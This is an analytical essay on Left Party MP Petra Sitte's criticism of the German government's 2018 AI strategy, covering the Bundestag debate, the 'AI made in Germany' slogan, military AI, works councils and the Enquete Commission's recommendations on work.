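# Petra Sitte's critique of the German federal government's 2018 AI strategy

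## What was the 2018 AI strategy, and what part did Petra Sitte have in the debate on it?

Germany's AI strategy (the "Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz") is a federal government plan, not a law, for funding, applying and steering artificial intelligence. Chancellor Angela Merkel's cabinet, a coalition of the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD), adopted it on 15 November 2018. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, debated it in February 2019, and the government published an update in December 2020.

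Petra Sitte was among the strategy's critics. She trained as an economist and sat in the Bundestag from 2005 to 2025 for Die Linke (The Left), a socialist party in opposition throughout the dispute. She argued that the government thought only about national competitiveness and left out the social questions. Her party colleague Jessica Tatti focused on labour issues.

### From key points to cabinet decision

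The cabinet first agreed on a key points paper, dated 18 July 2018, in which the federal government promised to finish a full strategy by the end of November (Bundesregierung, 2018). The paper drew on recommendations that an expert forum on autonomous systems had made in March 2017, and on a hearing on 29 May 2018 to which Merkel had invited specialists. The government also announced further hearings, some on social questions.

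The paper was twelve pages long. Fanta and Kurz (2018) criticized it the day it came out in *Eckpunkte für neue KI-Strategie*, an article for the news site Netzpolitik.org, because it had no definition of AI and no budget. They also found nothing in it on military research or on how society should share the gains from automation. Sitte raised the omission of military research in written questions that autumn.

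According to de.digital (2018), a government website on digital policy, the three ministries in charge spent the summer seeking opinions from associations, organisations and institutions active nationwide, from employers and trade unions, and from experts in workshops. This resulted in 109 written comments and six specialist forums (de.digital, *Federal government adopts artificial intelligence strategy*, 2018). The government later described this as a comprehensive public consultation, which is generous, since the invitation went to organisations and not to citizens at large.

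The cabinet then adopted the strategy at a retreat in Potsdam. The Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft, the association of large public research centres, welcomed the decision as good for Germany as a place to do research in a press release of the same day, *Helmholtz begrüßt die neue Strategie der Bundesregierung zu Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2018). Ministers mostly talked about the economy. The Bundesregierung's *AI*, a news item on the decision, quotes Economics Minister Peter Altmaier, who hoped that digitalisation would bring about 1.3 per cent of extra growth, more than any fundamental innovation since the steam engine. It also quotes an interview from two days earlier in which Merkel linked leadership in AI to Germany's prosperity and also to its ability to defend European values, human dignity and privacy.

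When the strategy came out, two bodies with a mandate to consider the ethics and social effects of AI had only just begun work. The government's own Data Ethics Commission had made some recommendations for the strategy but would not deliver its final report until autumn 2019. The Bundestag's study commission on AI reported in October 2020. Fanta and Kurz had already objected in July that the government was not waiting for either body. The government responded by calling the strategy a framework that it would develop further at the beginning of 2020. The update (Bundesregierung 2020) is dated December of that year.

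### What the government promised

The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), the government's own English version of the text, opens with a definition of AI, which closed at least one of the gaps that the July critics found. The government limited itself to "weak" AI, meaning systems that solve specific problems, and left aside "strong" AI, meaning systems that match or exceed human intellect. Its definition of weak AI covered machine-based proofs, expert systems, pattern recognition (which includes machine learning), robotics, and the interaction of people with machines through language, images and gestures.

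It then set itself three goals, "each of which is of equal ranking":

- to make Germany and Europe a leading centre for AI and so help to safeguard Germany's competitiveness;
- to develop and use AI responsibly and for the good of society;
- to integrate AI in society in ethical, legal, cultural and institutional terms, through a broad public dialogue and active policy.

Sitte's complaint amounts to a denial that the strategy's goals rank equally. In the strategy's summary, the government listed ten measures for competitiveness, seven for responsible use and four for integration in society. The count is a crude gauge, since a programme of professorships and a round table with data protection authorities each count as one, but it gives some idea of where the drafters had most to offer.

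The ministries for Education and Research, for Economic Affairs and Energy, and for Labour and Social Affairs jointly led the strategy. They divided the work into twelve fields of action. Four concern research, innovation clusters, the transfer of results to business, and start-ups. Two concern the labour market and the training of skilled workers. The other six cover the state's use of AI, access to data, the regulatory framework, technical standards, networking at home and abroad, and dialogue with society.

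The largest promise was funding of around €3 billion, which the government intended to provide up to and including 2025. It had put a first €500 million into the 2019 budget for that year and the following ones. It expected business, science and the Länder (the federal states) to add at least as much again. Most of the federal money was to go into research.

The strategy called for at least 100 additional AI professorships at universities, a programme for junior researchers, and internationally competitive pay and working conditions. The government also planned to expand the existing centres of excellence and found new ones to form a national network of at least twelve "centres and application hubs". A joint research network with France, described as a "virtual centre", was to draw on existing institutes in both countries.

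The strategy gave a good deal of attention to small and medium-sized firms, the Mittelstand, because the government thought Germany was strong in research but slow to turn results into products. "AI trainers" based at existing advice centres for these firms were to contact at least 1,000 companies a year. The government also wanted to help firms set up test beds. For new companies, it offered more venture capital and a doubled 2019 budget for EXIST, the programme that supports start-ups from universities.

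The government included the slogan "AI made in Germany" under the strategy's competitiveness goal and declared that it should become "a globally recognised quality mark". In its news item on the decision, it also presented the slogan as an ethical commitment, a brand for secure applications that serve the common good and rest on European values.

Under its other two goals, the government announced an AI Observatory to monitor the technology's effects, a national strategy for further training, and protection for co-determination, employees' legal right to take part in workplace decisions through elected works councils. It also aimed for 50 flagship applications for the environment and climate, and a fund for work on digital technology and society.

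### Karliczek's four pillars

On 15 February 2019, three months after the cabinet decision, the Bundestag held a one-hour debate on the strategy. Research Minister Anja Karliczek of the CDU opened it with a speech, which the government published the same day as *Rede der Bundesministerin für Bildung und Forschung, Anja Karliczek* (Karliczek, 2019). She explained the strategy as four pillars.

Her first pillar was the economy. The government would help firms, especially the Mittelstand, to use AI, and would bring research and practice closer together. She said that only then could Germany keep up in the competition between the United States and China. She included the €3 billion and the aim of making Germany the world's leading location for AI under this pillar. The second pillar was talent, with the 100 professorships and the programme for young researchers. The third was networks. She listed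 four recently founded centres in Berlin, Munich, Dortmund and Tübingen, which the government would link with the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and with existing centres for big data. She also mentioned work with Japan on autonomous driving and, above all, cooperation with France.

The fourth pillar was values. She told the chamber that Germany would accept neither total state control, as in China, nor the American way, but would follow its own path based on a Christian view of humanity. She said technology had to serve people, and human dignity, personal rights and individual freedom came first. With these principles, she said, Germany would make "AI made in Germany" shine.

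The four pillars do not match the strategy's three goals. Business, talent and networks all fall under the goal of competitiveness, so the fourth pillar has to cover most of the other two goals. The research minister mentioned work only as one of the things that AI is changing. She did not mention retraining, works councils or the AI Observatory, although all of them are in the strategy. This is probably partly because another ministry was responsible for work, and a research minister with only a few minutes to speak will talk about research. Still, members had just heard her version of the strategy when Sitte spoke that morning, as the fifth speaker.

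The other opposition parties mostly criticised the strategy on different grounds. According to the Bundestag's verbatim record, *Plenarprotokoll 19/81* (2019), Joana Cotar of the far-right AfD called the funding a drop in the ocean compared with Chinese spending. Mario Brandenburg of the liberal FDP wanted measurable targets, arguing that without them nobody could tell when the strategy had succeeded. Dieter Janecek of the Greens said the environment was missing, though he agreed with Sitte that the government had to bring people along. All three parties had their own motions on the agenda, while Die Linke had none under that item and made its case in two short speeches by Sitte and Tatti. Sitte mainly argued that the government had thought only in terms of competition and Germany as a business location.

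### Sitte's offices and instruments

Sitte was born in Dresden in 1960, studied economics in Halle and took her doctorate there in 1987. She sat in the state parliament of Saxony-Anhalt from 1990 until she moved to the Bundestag in 2005. In the Bundestag she was a deputy chair of Die Linke's parliamentary group and served on the Committee on Education, Research and Technology Assessment and on the Digital Agenda Committee. Minutes of the Bundestag (2023) still list her as a full member of its digital committee. She did not stand for re-election in 2025.

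Sitte was closely involved through the research committee, which led parliament's work on the AI strategy. She was her group's rapporteur for the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2019), the committee's report on the other opposition parties' AI motions. The report came out two days before the February debate.

An opposition party in the Bundestag loses nearly every vote, but it can question the government through a minor interpellation (Kleine Anfrage). A parliamentary group submits written questions, the government has to answer in writing, and the Bundestag publishes both. On 8 October 2018, while the ministries were still drafting the AI strategy, Sitte, Achelwilm and colleagues (2018) asked more than two dozen questions about it in *Erarbeitung einer KI-Strategie der Bundesregierung*. Thirteen members signed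 by name, including Tatti.

The research ministry replied for the whole government on 5 November, ten days before the cabinet decision. Some of its answers gave the opposition facts it could use. The Bundesregierung (2018) acknowledged that it had studied foreign AI strategies but had not coordinated its own with any other state, and that the European Union's expert group on AI had played no part in the drafting. On military use, it said that the defence ministry was studying AI but had no separate strategy for it. Other answers were less informative. When asked how the three lead ministries divided the work, the ministry replied that all three were in charge. It answered a request for a list of the expert hearings by referring the questioners to an earlier reply to a Green member.

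The Enquete Commission on AI gave Sitte a second platform. The Bundestag sets up such commissions, made up of members of parliament and outside experts, to study large questions that cut across its ordinary committees. They end with a report and recommendations that do not bind the government. Die Linke voted jointly with the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the FDP to create the AI commission on 28 June 2018, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018). Sitte knew the format from an earlier Enquete Commission on the internet and digital society. The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe Medienkompetenz* (2010) lists her as a voting member of that commission's media literacy group, to which Constanze Kurz, co-author of the critical article of July 2018, also belonged.

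Sitte was a full member of the AI commission, whose detailed work took place in six project groups. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a list from June of that year, places her in the groups on health and on media, neither of which she chaired. Tatti sat in the groups on the economy and on work, education and research. Anke Domscheit-Berg, the third member of parliament for Die Linke with a regular seat in the groups, chaired the one on the state and also sat in the one on mobility. This division of labour helps to explain why Tatti made the party's detailed case about workers, while Sitte spoke about the strategy as a whole.

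Sitte also gave Die Linke's summing-up at the commission's public closing event on 28 September 2020 (Bundestag programme, *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!*, 2020). A month later the commission's 38 members presented a report of some 800 pages (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung*, 2020). Die Linke was the only parliamentary group to abstain on it, according to Hoffmann's *Nicht besonders clever* (2020). Sitte explained the abstention to the press, raising much the same objection that she had made to the government's strategy in February 2019.

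## Why did Sitte object to "AI made in Germany"?

In her speech of 15 February 2019, Sitte told the Bundestag that anyone who talks of "AI made in Germany" has completely misunderstood the nature of the process. She did not explain the remark, but she went on to say that other countries were all writing much the same strategy, and asked why they did not share the work. She therefore seems to have objected mainly to treating AI as a race between nations. She also made the wider criticism that the government had skipped the question of what AI was for.

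### What she said

According to the Bundestag's verbatim record, Sitte began with the term "AI" itself. She said that AI unsettles some people while others look forward to it, which was one more reason to call it what it really is, machine learning or even "automated statistics". She granted that this sounds a little dull beside futuristic ideas of a strong AI that replaces people. For the foreseeable future, though, she expected self-learning systems that gather a kind of experience in recognising patterns and then make decisions. She said such systems already matched or outperformed people in single fields such as image recognition, chess and Go.

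Sitte then said that, as with any technology, people are responsible for how they use AI and for the ethics of that use. She repeated a remark from one of the many debates she had attended, that we need to fear human stupidity, not artificial intelligence. The SPD and the Greens applauded along with her own group.

"Automated statistics" still partly describes how AI systems learn, but it is now a poor guide to what they can do. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the company's AI, Claude, had helped find the proof. It is written in a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct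 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Few people would call that pattern recognition. The government's expectations were no higher than Sitte's, since its strategy dealt only with "weak" AI.

Sitte's policy argument hardly depends on the forecast. Who benefits from AI, who answers for it and whether states cooperate will remain open questions as the systems get stronger, and will probably become more pressing. Sitte also used the modest description of AI to push back against the idea that machines would replace people. That reassurance did depend on the forecast, and it is harder to give now.

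Sitte then turned to the government's paper. She had nothing against its opening statement that technology should serve people, but said that exactly this level was missing from the details. She described the paper's logic as "rein wettbewerbsorientiert, rein standortpolitisch", purely about competition and purely about Germany as a business location. After remarking on the slogan, she complained that the national strategies were all rather alike, down to the examples people kept presenting. She asked why countries did not divide the work between them, and why they put something like an AI arms race at the top.

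Sitte wanted a public discussion about the aims and ethics of AI, and she listed what it should settle:

- what makes sense for society, and what people want;
- how to prevent discrimination against individuals and groups;
- how to secure good work;
- which safety standards are necessary;
- which regulatory decisions would push back the concentration of monopoly power.

She also called for transparency, control, clear responsibilities and a decision on AI-based weapons, which she said members could reject that very day. She argued that the government had not presented a strategy, only a catalogue of the ministries' measures. She called this highly negligent because, in an information society with an insatiable appetite for data, the shape of human freedom in the twenty-first century was at stake.

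### Was the strategy "purely" about competition?

Taken literally, "purely" is wrong, because two of the strategy's three goals concern the common good and the place of AI in society. Towards these goals, the German Federal Government promised research into systems that can explain their decisions, and tools to help people manage their consent to the use of their data. It planned regional centres where researchers and practitioners would work out how to use AI to create a good working environment. It also wanted criteria for judging the environmental impact of AI, and more research on robots for nursing care. Several of these plans directly concern the questions that Sitte wanted asked.

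Sitte's objection is better supported if she meant the government's stated reasons. In the strategy, the government argued that strict privacy standards build trust and "can therefore give German and European companies a competitive advantage internationally". It also wanted business models based on German data to respect people's control over their own data and to become "new top exports". Sitte's remark about the opening was generous, because in the foreword the government listed the aim that technology should serve society and individuals third, after the need for strong research and the wishes of business, science and policy-makers.

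The Social Democrats, the coalition party closest to Sitte on social questions, argued similarly. On the day of the debate, the SPD group's press release *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Schüle and Mohrs 2019) described Europe's variety of ideas and values as "our competitive advantage" and the careful handling of data as a locational advantage. Fanta and Kurz had already noted in July 2018 that the key points paper praised AI above all for its benefits to the German economy.

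Justifying social aims by their commercial use is not obviously bad, since a company that protects privacy to win customers still protects privacy. But the aims can conflict, for example when a firm could sell more by collecting more data, and a list of equally ranked goals gives no guidance on what to do then. Sitte's "purely" is therefore too strong, but her claim is defensible if it means that the government had social aims and often justified them by their commercial use.

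Sitte also charged that the paper was only a catalogue of the ministries' measures, which seems to conflict with her claim that a single logic ran through the whole text. Both could be true if the measures leaned in one direction without anyone having set priorities among them, but Sitte did not say so. Others made similar criticisms. Marc Jongen of the AfD called the paper a string of declarations of intent, and Mario Brandenburg of the FDP spoke of a "best of" the ministries' theses on AI. Tatti made the same complaint about the chapter on work.

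### Does a German label rule out partners?

Chancellor Merkel's explanation of the slogan fits Sitte's reading. When she presented the strategy, she said that Germany could not claim to be among the world leaders in AI. DWIH New York's *Germany Commits €3 Billion to AI* reports that she wanted the country to join the leaders and to make "Made in Germany" a trademark in this field too. The strategy also describes the label in milder terms, as an approach to technology that creates benefits "for the country and society".

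Neither version excludes working with others, and the government had fairly detailed plans for doing so. With France, it wanted:

- a joint programme for basic research, with a call for proposals every year;
- staff exchanges, summer schools and joint doctorates;
- shared test beds and data sets;
- bilateral clusters for particular industries, such as health care and robotics.

The German government planned a cluster with other European partners to fund joint research projects for five years. In the medium term, it hoped for a network of scientists and businesses across Europe with shared values and common rules, which it called "European AI". The IIEA's *Germany's New AI Strategy* describes Germany as wanting to help shape a distinctly European brand of AI, especially with France.

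Karliczek had already partly answered Sitte's question about dividing the work. A few minutes earlier, Karliczek had told the chamber that Germany's strength lay in "Arbeitsteiligkeit", the division of labour, and had given the joint research with Japan as her example.

However, the government mostly wanted partners to compete better with others. According to the strategy, pooling money, infrastructure and data is the only way to reach a scale "that is competitive at an international level". Economics Minister Altmaier had the same aim in December 2018 when he called for "a kind of Airbus for AI" (quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Germany seeks European cooperation on artificial intelligence*). Airbus is a good example of European cooperation, and its purpose was to compete with American planemakers. Sitte was instead asking for a division of labour that would make competition less important.

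The government's plan to put national work before European cooperation also supports Sitte's objection. The government had told Die Linke that its strategy reflected national priorities and needs, which would then be the basis for Germany's part in European measures. It saw a need to consult the German players first on measures that involved France or other countries. The CDU/CSU was even more explicit in the research committee, where it said it preferred to build a national network and develop Germany's own strengths before turning to its European neighbours.

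Die Linke had a concrete reason to think this was the wrong way round. Members of the committee had travelled to France and met Cédric Villani, the mathematician and member of parliament largely responsible for the French AI strategy. According to the party's account in the Bundestag's committee report, Villani thought that German AI research had some catching up to do but that Germany was good at transferring results into practice, while France was more or less the reverse. If so, the two countries had complementary strengths, and planning together from the start would have made sense. This was only Villani's opinion, and the German government thought Germany was strong in research and weak in transfer. But that disagreement was also a reason for the two countries to discuss their views before writing a strategy.

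Sitte's speech did not address a serious argument against her position. The German Federal Government held that AI would reliably respect European values only if critical hardware and software were under European control, with "no dependency on third parties". If that is right, a country or continent must be competitive in AI before it can decide anything about the ethics of AI or achieve its social aims. A strict international division of labour would leave Germany relying on others for whatever it did not make. Sitte could have replied that dependence on friendly democracies is tolerable, or that international rules matter more than ownership, but her speech lasted a few minutes and made neither argument.

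The next government continued to use the slogan. In November 2023 the digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced Mission KI, an initiative to develop testing standards and a voluntary seal of approval for AI based on them. In a statement published by VDE (2023), he said that "AI made in Germany" could become an international competitive advantage. acatech (2023) described the seal as a "voluntary German AI quality label". Five years after the strategy, a minister was still promoting the idea mainly as a competitive advantage, although Sitte had also asked for common testing standards.

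### The Greens' answer was Europe

The Greens also disliked the slogan, but they thought its scope was too narrow. Anna Christmann told the chamber that relying on "AI made in Germany" instead of "AI made in Europe" was a mistake. In her view, the government was getting lost in tiny activities, such as 20 AI trainers and twelve centres, when it should have backed a European research network. She pointed out that the web had come out of CERN, the research centre near Geneva, but few of the applications built on it had come from Europe. She hoped Europe could set the world's standards this time. Andreas Steier of the CDU called out that all this was in the strategy, which was partly true.

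Christmann's group had set out the alternative in a motion dated 9 November 2018, six days before the cabinet decision. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Christmann, Janecek and colleagues, 2018) rejected a "blind race" with the United States or China and called for an independent European path that kept social justice and civil liberties in view. It asked for €100 million for European research institutes in 2019 and a global AI summit modelled on the climate conferences. Sitte could agree with this much, but the motion also warned that Germany was lagging behind other countries and might not be able to keep up. It made the argument about dependence more clearly than the government did, saying that only those who understand AI and invest in technological leadership can shape it by their own rules.

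With "AI made in Europe", the Greens shifted the competition from nations to continents. Part of Sitte's objection still applies, since the slogan also divides the world into rival producers. Die Linke nevertheless supported the Greens' motion.

The research committee dealt with the three opposition motions on 12 December 2018. Die Linke voted for the Greens' motion and against those of the AfD and the FDP, as it did again in the plenary in February. The committee's report does not name speakers, so the arguments it records are the party's and not necessarily Sitte's own, though she was the party's rapporteur. Die Linke expressly backed the Greens' emphasis on sustainability and the common good, because it did not expect businesses to pursue these on their own. It disagreed with the basic direction of the government's strategy. It argued that every country with an AI strategy wanted to lead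 and set similar priorities, although the problems were mostly global and called for cooperation. Sitte made the same argument in February, but less carefully.

The committee report gives no separate reasons for Die Linke's two rejections. The party probably rejected the FDP's motion because it asked for precise targets so that Germany would catch up with the United States and China, which is close to the opposite of what Die Linke wanted.

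Die Linke did not fully support the Greens either. On the interior committee, it voted with the coalition and the AfD to reject the Greens' motion, and on the defence committee it abstained. Again, no reasons are on record. The motion would have allowed security authorities to use AI within the limits set by the highest courts, and called for a ban only on lethal weapons with autonomous functions. Perhaps neither provision went far enough for Die Linke, but that is a guess.

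### How the coalition replied

No coalition speaker answered Sitte by name. Manja Schüle of the SPD, who spoke before her, defended the strategy against people who found it too slow and timid. She listed the new centres and professorships and insisted that the strategy was for putting plans into practice. She touched on Sitte's theme when she said that Germany would neither monitor people's behaviour, as in China, nor exploit it purely for profit, as in the United States, and that in Germany people were at the centre as responsible citizens. Her party had sounded less sure in November. In *Künstliche Intelligenz weitergedacht*, a press release issued on the day of the cabinet decision, Schüle, Westphal and Tack (2018) promised that the SPD group would not concentrate on business support alone when implementing the strategy, which suggests that they saw some risk of this.

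Falko Mohrs, also of the SPD, came closest to a rebuttal. He said the strategy was about AI that assists people and extends their abilities, and that technical progress is never an end in itself and has to improve society. But he also cited studies that expected AI to raise Germany's economic output by more than 11 per cent, or €430 billion, by 2030. That alone, he said, was an important reason to put AI at the centre of the government's work. He ended by saying Germany and Europe should become the world market leader.

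A few speeches later, his party colleague René Röspel asked whether Germany should try to match American and Chinese spending. He pointed out that China had 17 times as many people as Germany, and said nobody could seriously consider spending 17 times as much to catch up. He saw a good deal of panic in how Germans looked at the two countries' budgets. He thought it better to ask what kind of society they wanted and how AI could help people live better, even if Germany then did not become the market leader. Röspel did not attack the strategy itself, but his argument was very close to Sitte's, and he belonged to the governing coalition. His speech also shows that the coalition had not agreed on what the strategy was for, which gives some support to her claim that it was not really a strategy.

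Nadine Schön of the CDU/CSU replied to the Greens that the complaint about a lack of European involvement was completely misplaced, because the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence was just taking the lead in CLAIRE, a European research network. This is a fair point against the claim that Germany was working alone, but it does not address what the networks should aim at.

Only Ronja Kemmer, also of the CDU/CSU, addressed Die Linke directly. She said that it accused the government of inaction but was the only group in the debate without a motion of its own, and suggested that it start with itself. The stenographers did not record what Sitte called out in response. Kemmer's remark did not address the argument about competition, but it did identify a real weakness. Sitte had good questions, but her group had not put a text before the Bundestag that tried to answer them. Kemmer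 told the Greens that AI made in Germany and AI made in Europe belonged together.

### Military use

The coalition did not respond to Sitte's point about weapons in the plenary. She and her colleagues had already asked, in question 24 of their October 2018 interpellation, whether the strategy would deal with military AI and, if so, why the key points paper omitted it. The federal government answered that the defence ministry had helped coordinate the paper, but did not explain the omission. It added that the Cyber Innovation Hub, the armed forces' unit for digital innovation, was not working on AI at the time.

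The finished strategy devotes only one sentence to military AI, leaving research for external security and military purposes to the responsible ministries. In the research committee, the government's representative defended this separation, saying that the government wanted to fund technology for the benefit of civil society and expressly rejected any mixing of civilian and military programmes. Die Linke had asked how calls to outlaw autonomous weapons were compatible with the drones Germany was developing with Israel, which could carry weapons, but the committee's report contains no answer.

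There was less disagreement about autonomous weapons than Sitte's speech suggests. In the same committee meeting, the SPD called on the government to support a ban at the United Nations, and recalled that Germany and France had started a process in 2014 to outlaw such weapons. Even the AfD, in its motion, opposed fully autonomous weapons that decide directly over life and death. But Sitte rejected all "AI-based" weapons systems, which would include a missile that uses image recognition to find its target, even if a soldier gives the order to fire. In committee, her party had asked only for an international ban on autonomous weapons. She did not explain the difference, although a ban on every weapon that contains machine learning would reach much further than anything the other parties had proposed.

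The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the CDU, also objected to the strategy's silence on security policy, but it wanted something quite different from Sitte. Junge Welt's *Bundeswehr* (2019) quotes the foundation as criticising a glaring gap. Unlike the Russian and American papers, the German one did not mention security policy, although AI could support cyberattacks and lethal autonomous weapons. The foundation wanted the government to close the gap.

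## What did Die Linke say was missing for workers and society?

Sitte had asked in passing how to secure good work. Jessica Tatti, who spoke for Die Linke six speakers later, devoted her whole speech to the subject. Tatti said the government was announcing a great change in working life but responding with plans it already had.

According to the Bundestag's record, she began by defining a strategy as a long-term plan for reaching precise goals, with the necessary resources and interim goals that people can check against figures. The strategy's chapter on work does badly by that standard. In five pages, the government named no sum of money and very little that anyone could check later. The main exceptions are a date, summer 2019, for a national strategy on further training, and a promise of one "Centre for the Future" in each eastern German state to offer training and advice.

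The government seems to have left out measurable targets deliberately. Mario Brandenburg, who had also called for them that morning, said the government had told the FDP that performance indicators were out of place in a holistic strategy.

### Training, works councils and employee data

The government began its chapter on work by saying that AI would take the changes in working life "to a new level" compared with earlier automation. Tatti quoted this and praised the stated aim of improving workers' well-being, but asked which measures reflected this new level.

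Sitte thought the focus on further training was right but the ideas were old, because the government had already put them in its general digital strategy and in the Opportunities for Qualifications Act of 2018. She was right about this, since the AI strategy itself refers to that act, which the cabinet had approved in draft two months earlier. Under the act, the state helps pay for training and wages when technology threatens someone's job, regardless of the person's age or schooling or the size of the firm.

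Lack of novelty is a weak objection by itself, because an old measure can still suit a new problem. Participants in the government's own consultation had raised the more difficult point that many small firms could not spare staff for courses because their order books were full. The government offered funding for training inside such firms and left the question of working time to a later training strategy, which it presented with employers, unions and the states in June 2019.

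Tatti also welcomed the plans on co-determination and employee data protection. She said that the government seemed to be approaching the demands of the unions and her own group, if at a snail's pace, but that here too there was nothing new. This was the least fair part of her speech. The general intention may have been old, but the government had named three specific changes to the Works Constitution Act, the law that governs works councils, and she mentioned none of them:

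- Section 90, under which employers must inform and consult the works council about planned changes to work, would expressly cover AI.
- Section 95, which gives works councils a say over the criteria for hiring, transfers and dismissals, would also apply when employers use AI for these.
- Employers and works councils would be able to agree on an outside IT expert when a firm introduces technology that can monitor its staff.

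Parliament passed all three changes in 2021, in the Works Council Modernisation Act, and went further than the strategy on the third. When a works council has to assess AI to do its job, the law now treats an outside expert as necessary. Previously the council had to show that it needed one, and the employer could dispute it. The two sides still have to agree on the person and the cost. The other two changes were clarifications, and Section 90 still gives the works council a right to be consulted but no veto. The government had also promised to strengthen works councils' right to initiate training. The act lets either side call in a conciliation board when they disagree about training, but the board can only mediate.

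The 2021 act did not settle the matter for the unions. The DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), a special issue of the trade union federation's newsletter, calls for new and clear rules on co-determination. The federation's chair, Yasmin Fahimi, thinks firms often introduce AI in problematic ways. But a union federation will nearly always want more rights for works councils, so this is weak evidence that the act failed.

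"Snail's pace" fits employee data protection much better. In 2018 the government promised only to explore a separate law. The labour and interior ministries had a draft ready in October 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed the next month, before the cabinet had adopted it. In August 2025 the Bundesregierung (2025) told parliament that the labour ministry's think tank was developing rules on employee data. There was apparently still no act in February 2026. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide by the digital industry association Bitkom to the law that matters when firms and works councils negotiate over AI, has chapters on labour law, general data protection law, the EU's AI Act and the EU directive on platform work, but none on a German employee data act.

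### Is watching enough?

Tatti's last example was the AI Observatory. She said the government might at some point use its observations to examine whether to have non-binding audits of AI. She sarcastically called the government's apparent plan to shape the future by watching and commissioning reviews a really exciting approach. Meanwhile, she said, the delivery platform Deliveroo was dodging its responsibilities as an employer, and Amazon was using digital technology to monitor its workers at every turn.

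Tatti's summary of the plan is close to the strategy's text. The government wanted the observatory to track the spread and effects of AI, and to use the findings for guidelines on AI at work. It would then "examine" how to audit AI for use in companies, with benchmarks for employment, technical design, health and safety, and data protection. The English version does not specify whether firms would have to undergo these audits, so "non-binding" was her reading.

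René Röspel of the SPD interjected that the observatory was technology assessment and entirely the right approach, and that Sitte was now contradicting herself. He did not explain the contradiction, but his description of the observatory was accurate. In a written answer on how it would carry out the strategy, the federal government said it planned to set up the observatory in 2019 as a form of technology assessment, with particular attention to changes in working life.

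Technology assessment makes sense when a technology's effects are still unknown, as they were for most uses of AI at work in early 2019. Tatti had picked two cases, Deliveroo and Amazon, in which she thought the facts were already plain. Amazon is the better example, because Deliveroo's duties as an employer are a question of labour law and would arise even if people handed out the delivery jobs by telephone. The strategy points out that works councils already had a say when employers used AI to monitor performance, but that helps only where there is a works council. For platform workers, the government planned little more than a "House of the Self-employed", which would inform them about their right to organise and about ways to improve their pay and social security.

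When Röspel spoke, he asked how to change work so that people need not fear losing their job with nothing to replace it, and recommended looking at the proposals of ver.di, the service workers' union. He also asked how efficiency gains could strengthen social insurance, care and health services. He did not defend the chapter on work. On the day of the cabinet decision, Schüle and colleagues had insisted for the SPD group that higher productivity must not be the only aim, and that workers' well-being and more humane work had to count too. So the SPD and Die Linke wanted much the same for workers, but disagreed about whether the government's measures would achieve it.

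Neither Sitte nor Tatti emphasized job losses, but Martin Hebner of the AfD pressed the coalition on them. He had helped introduce an AI system that interpreted customers' letters at a large insurance company, and said that the next wave of job cuts followed in such cases. He asked how the government would help the employees. Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU answered with a forecast that the digital transformation would bring Germany a net gain of more than a million jobs, and pointed to further training for people who lost theirs.

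The labour ministry opened the observatory in March 2020, a little later than planned, to identify early how AI was affecting work and where action was needed. By 2025 the federal government described the observatory's focus as the use of AI in companies and public administration. It is less clear how much the observatory has found out. The DGB wrote in February 2026 that reliable studies of the concrete effects on employees, firms and the quality of work were rare. If that is right, the government fell short even in monitoring these effects, which is a worse failure than the one Tatti complained of. The tools have changed so fast, though, that any study of AI at work is soon out of date.

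### What the Enquete Commission recommended on work

Tatti and Röspel met again in the Enquete Commission's project group on work, education and research, which Röspel chaired. The group worked from October 2019 to June 2020, and the Bundestag published a summary of its preliminary results, dated 7 September 2020. In it, the majority of the group was fairly close to Tatti on co-determination and closer to Röspel on the need for research.

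The group had little evidence, as only 6 per cent of companies in Germany used AI in 2020 and another 22 per cent were testing it or planning to. Earlier waves of automation had created more jobs than they destroyed, but the group doubted that this was a reliable guide to AI, which might affect intellectual work that had mostly not been automated. It thought that sudden job losses and a shortage of skilled workers might occur at the same time. It also warned of a fine line between systems that assist workers and systems that restrict their decisions, speed up their work and devalue their experience.

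It therefore wanted more observation than the government had planned, with research programmes in addition to the observatory and monitoring of individual industries together with associations and unions. But it also wanted stronger rights:

- Employees and their representatives should help to decide what an AI system is for and how the firm sets it up, and keep their influence while it runs and changes.
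- They should have a right of co-determination and initiative on further training.
- They should have a say over how much work the system creates and how intense it is.
- They should have easy access to outside experts, paid for by the employer or the state.

The group was even stricter about personnel decisions, which it said people should continue to make. It also said employers should not feed AI data that employees cannot consciously control, presumably including things like the sound of a voice. Sascha Stowasser, an expert who advised the group, thought existing health and safety law was sufficient but the technical rules needed updating for devices such as smart glasses.

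The 2021 act met the demand for experts, but it gave works councils no new say over the amount of work and no power to force through a training plan. So Tatti had a point when she said that the government's plans did not match the change it predicted, and a majority of a cross-party group had now recommended more.

The group ran out of time to do more than touch on the future of social insurance, and suggested that another body take it up. So the group left largely unanswered the question that Röspel, its chair, had raised about who would benefit from the gains in efficiency.

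Members could enter dissenting opinions only in the final report. Schröder and Röspel (2020), who compiled a selection from the report for trade unionists, count 71 such opinions. Lothar Schröder, a former member of ver.di's executive who sat on the commission as an expert, also graded the report against 21 of the union's demands. He found 15 fully met, four partly met and two not met. The partly met demands include a special data protection law for employees and a duty for platform operators to pay into social insurance, both close to what Tatti had raised. The two unmet demands were state-funded part-time work for people in training and protection for whistleblowers.

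Schröder had helped to write the report he was assessing, and some of his judgments are generous. For example, he counted the demand that AI should create more jobs than it destroys as met, but a commission cannot make that happen by agreeing with it.

### The motions of 2023 and 2026

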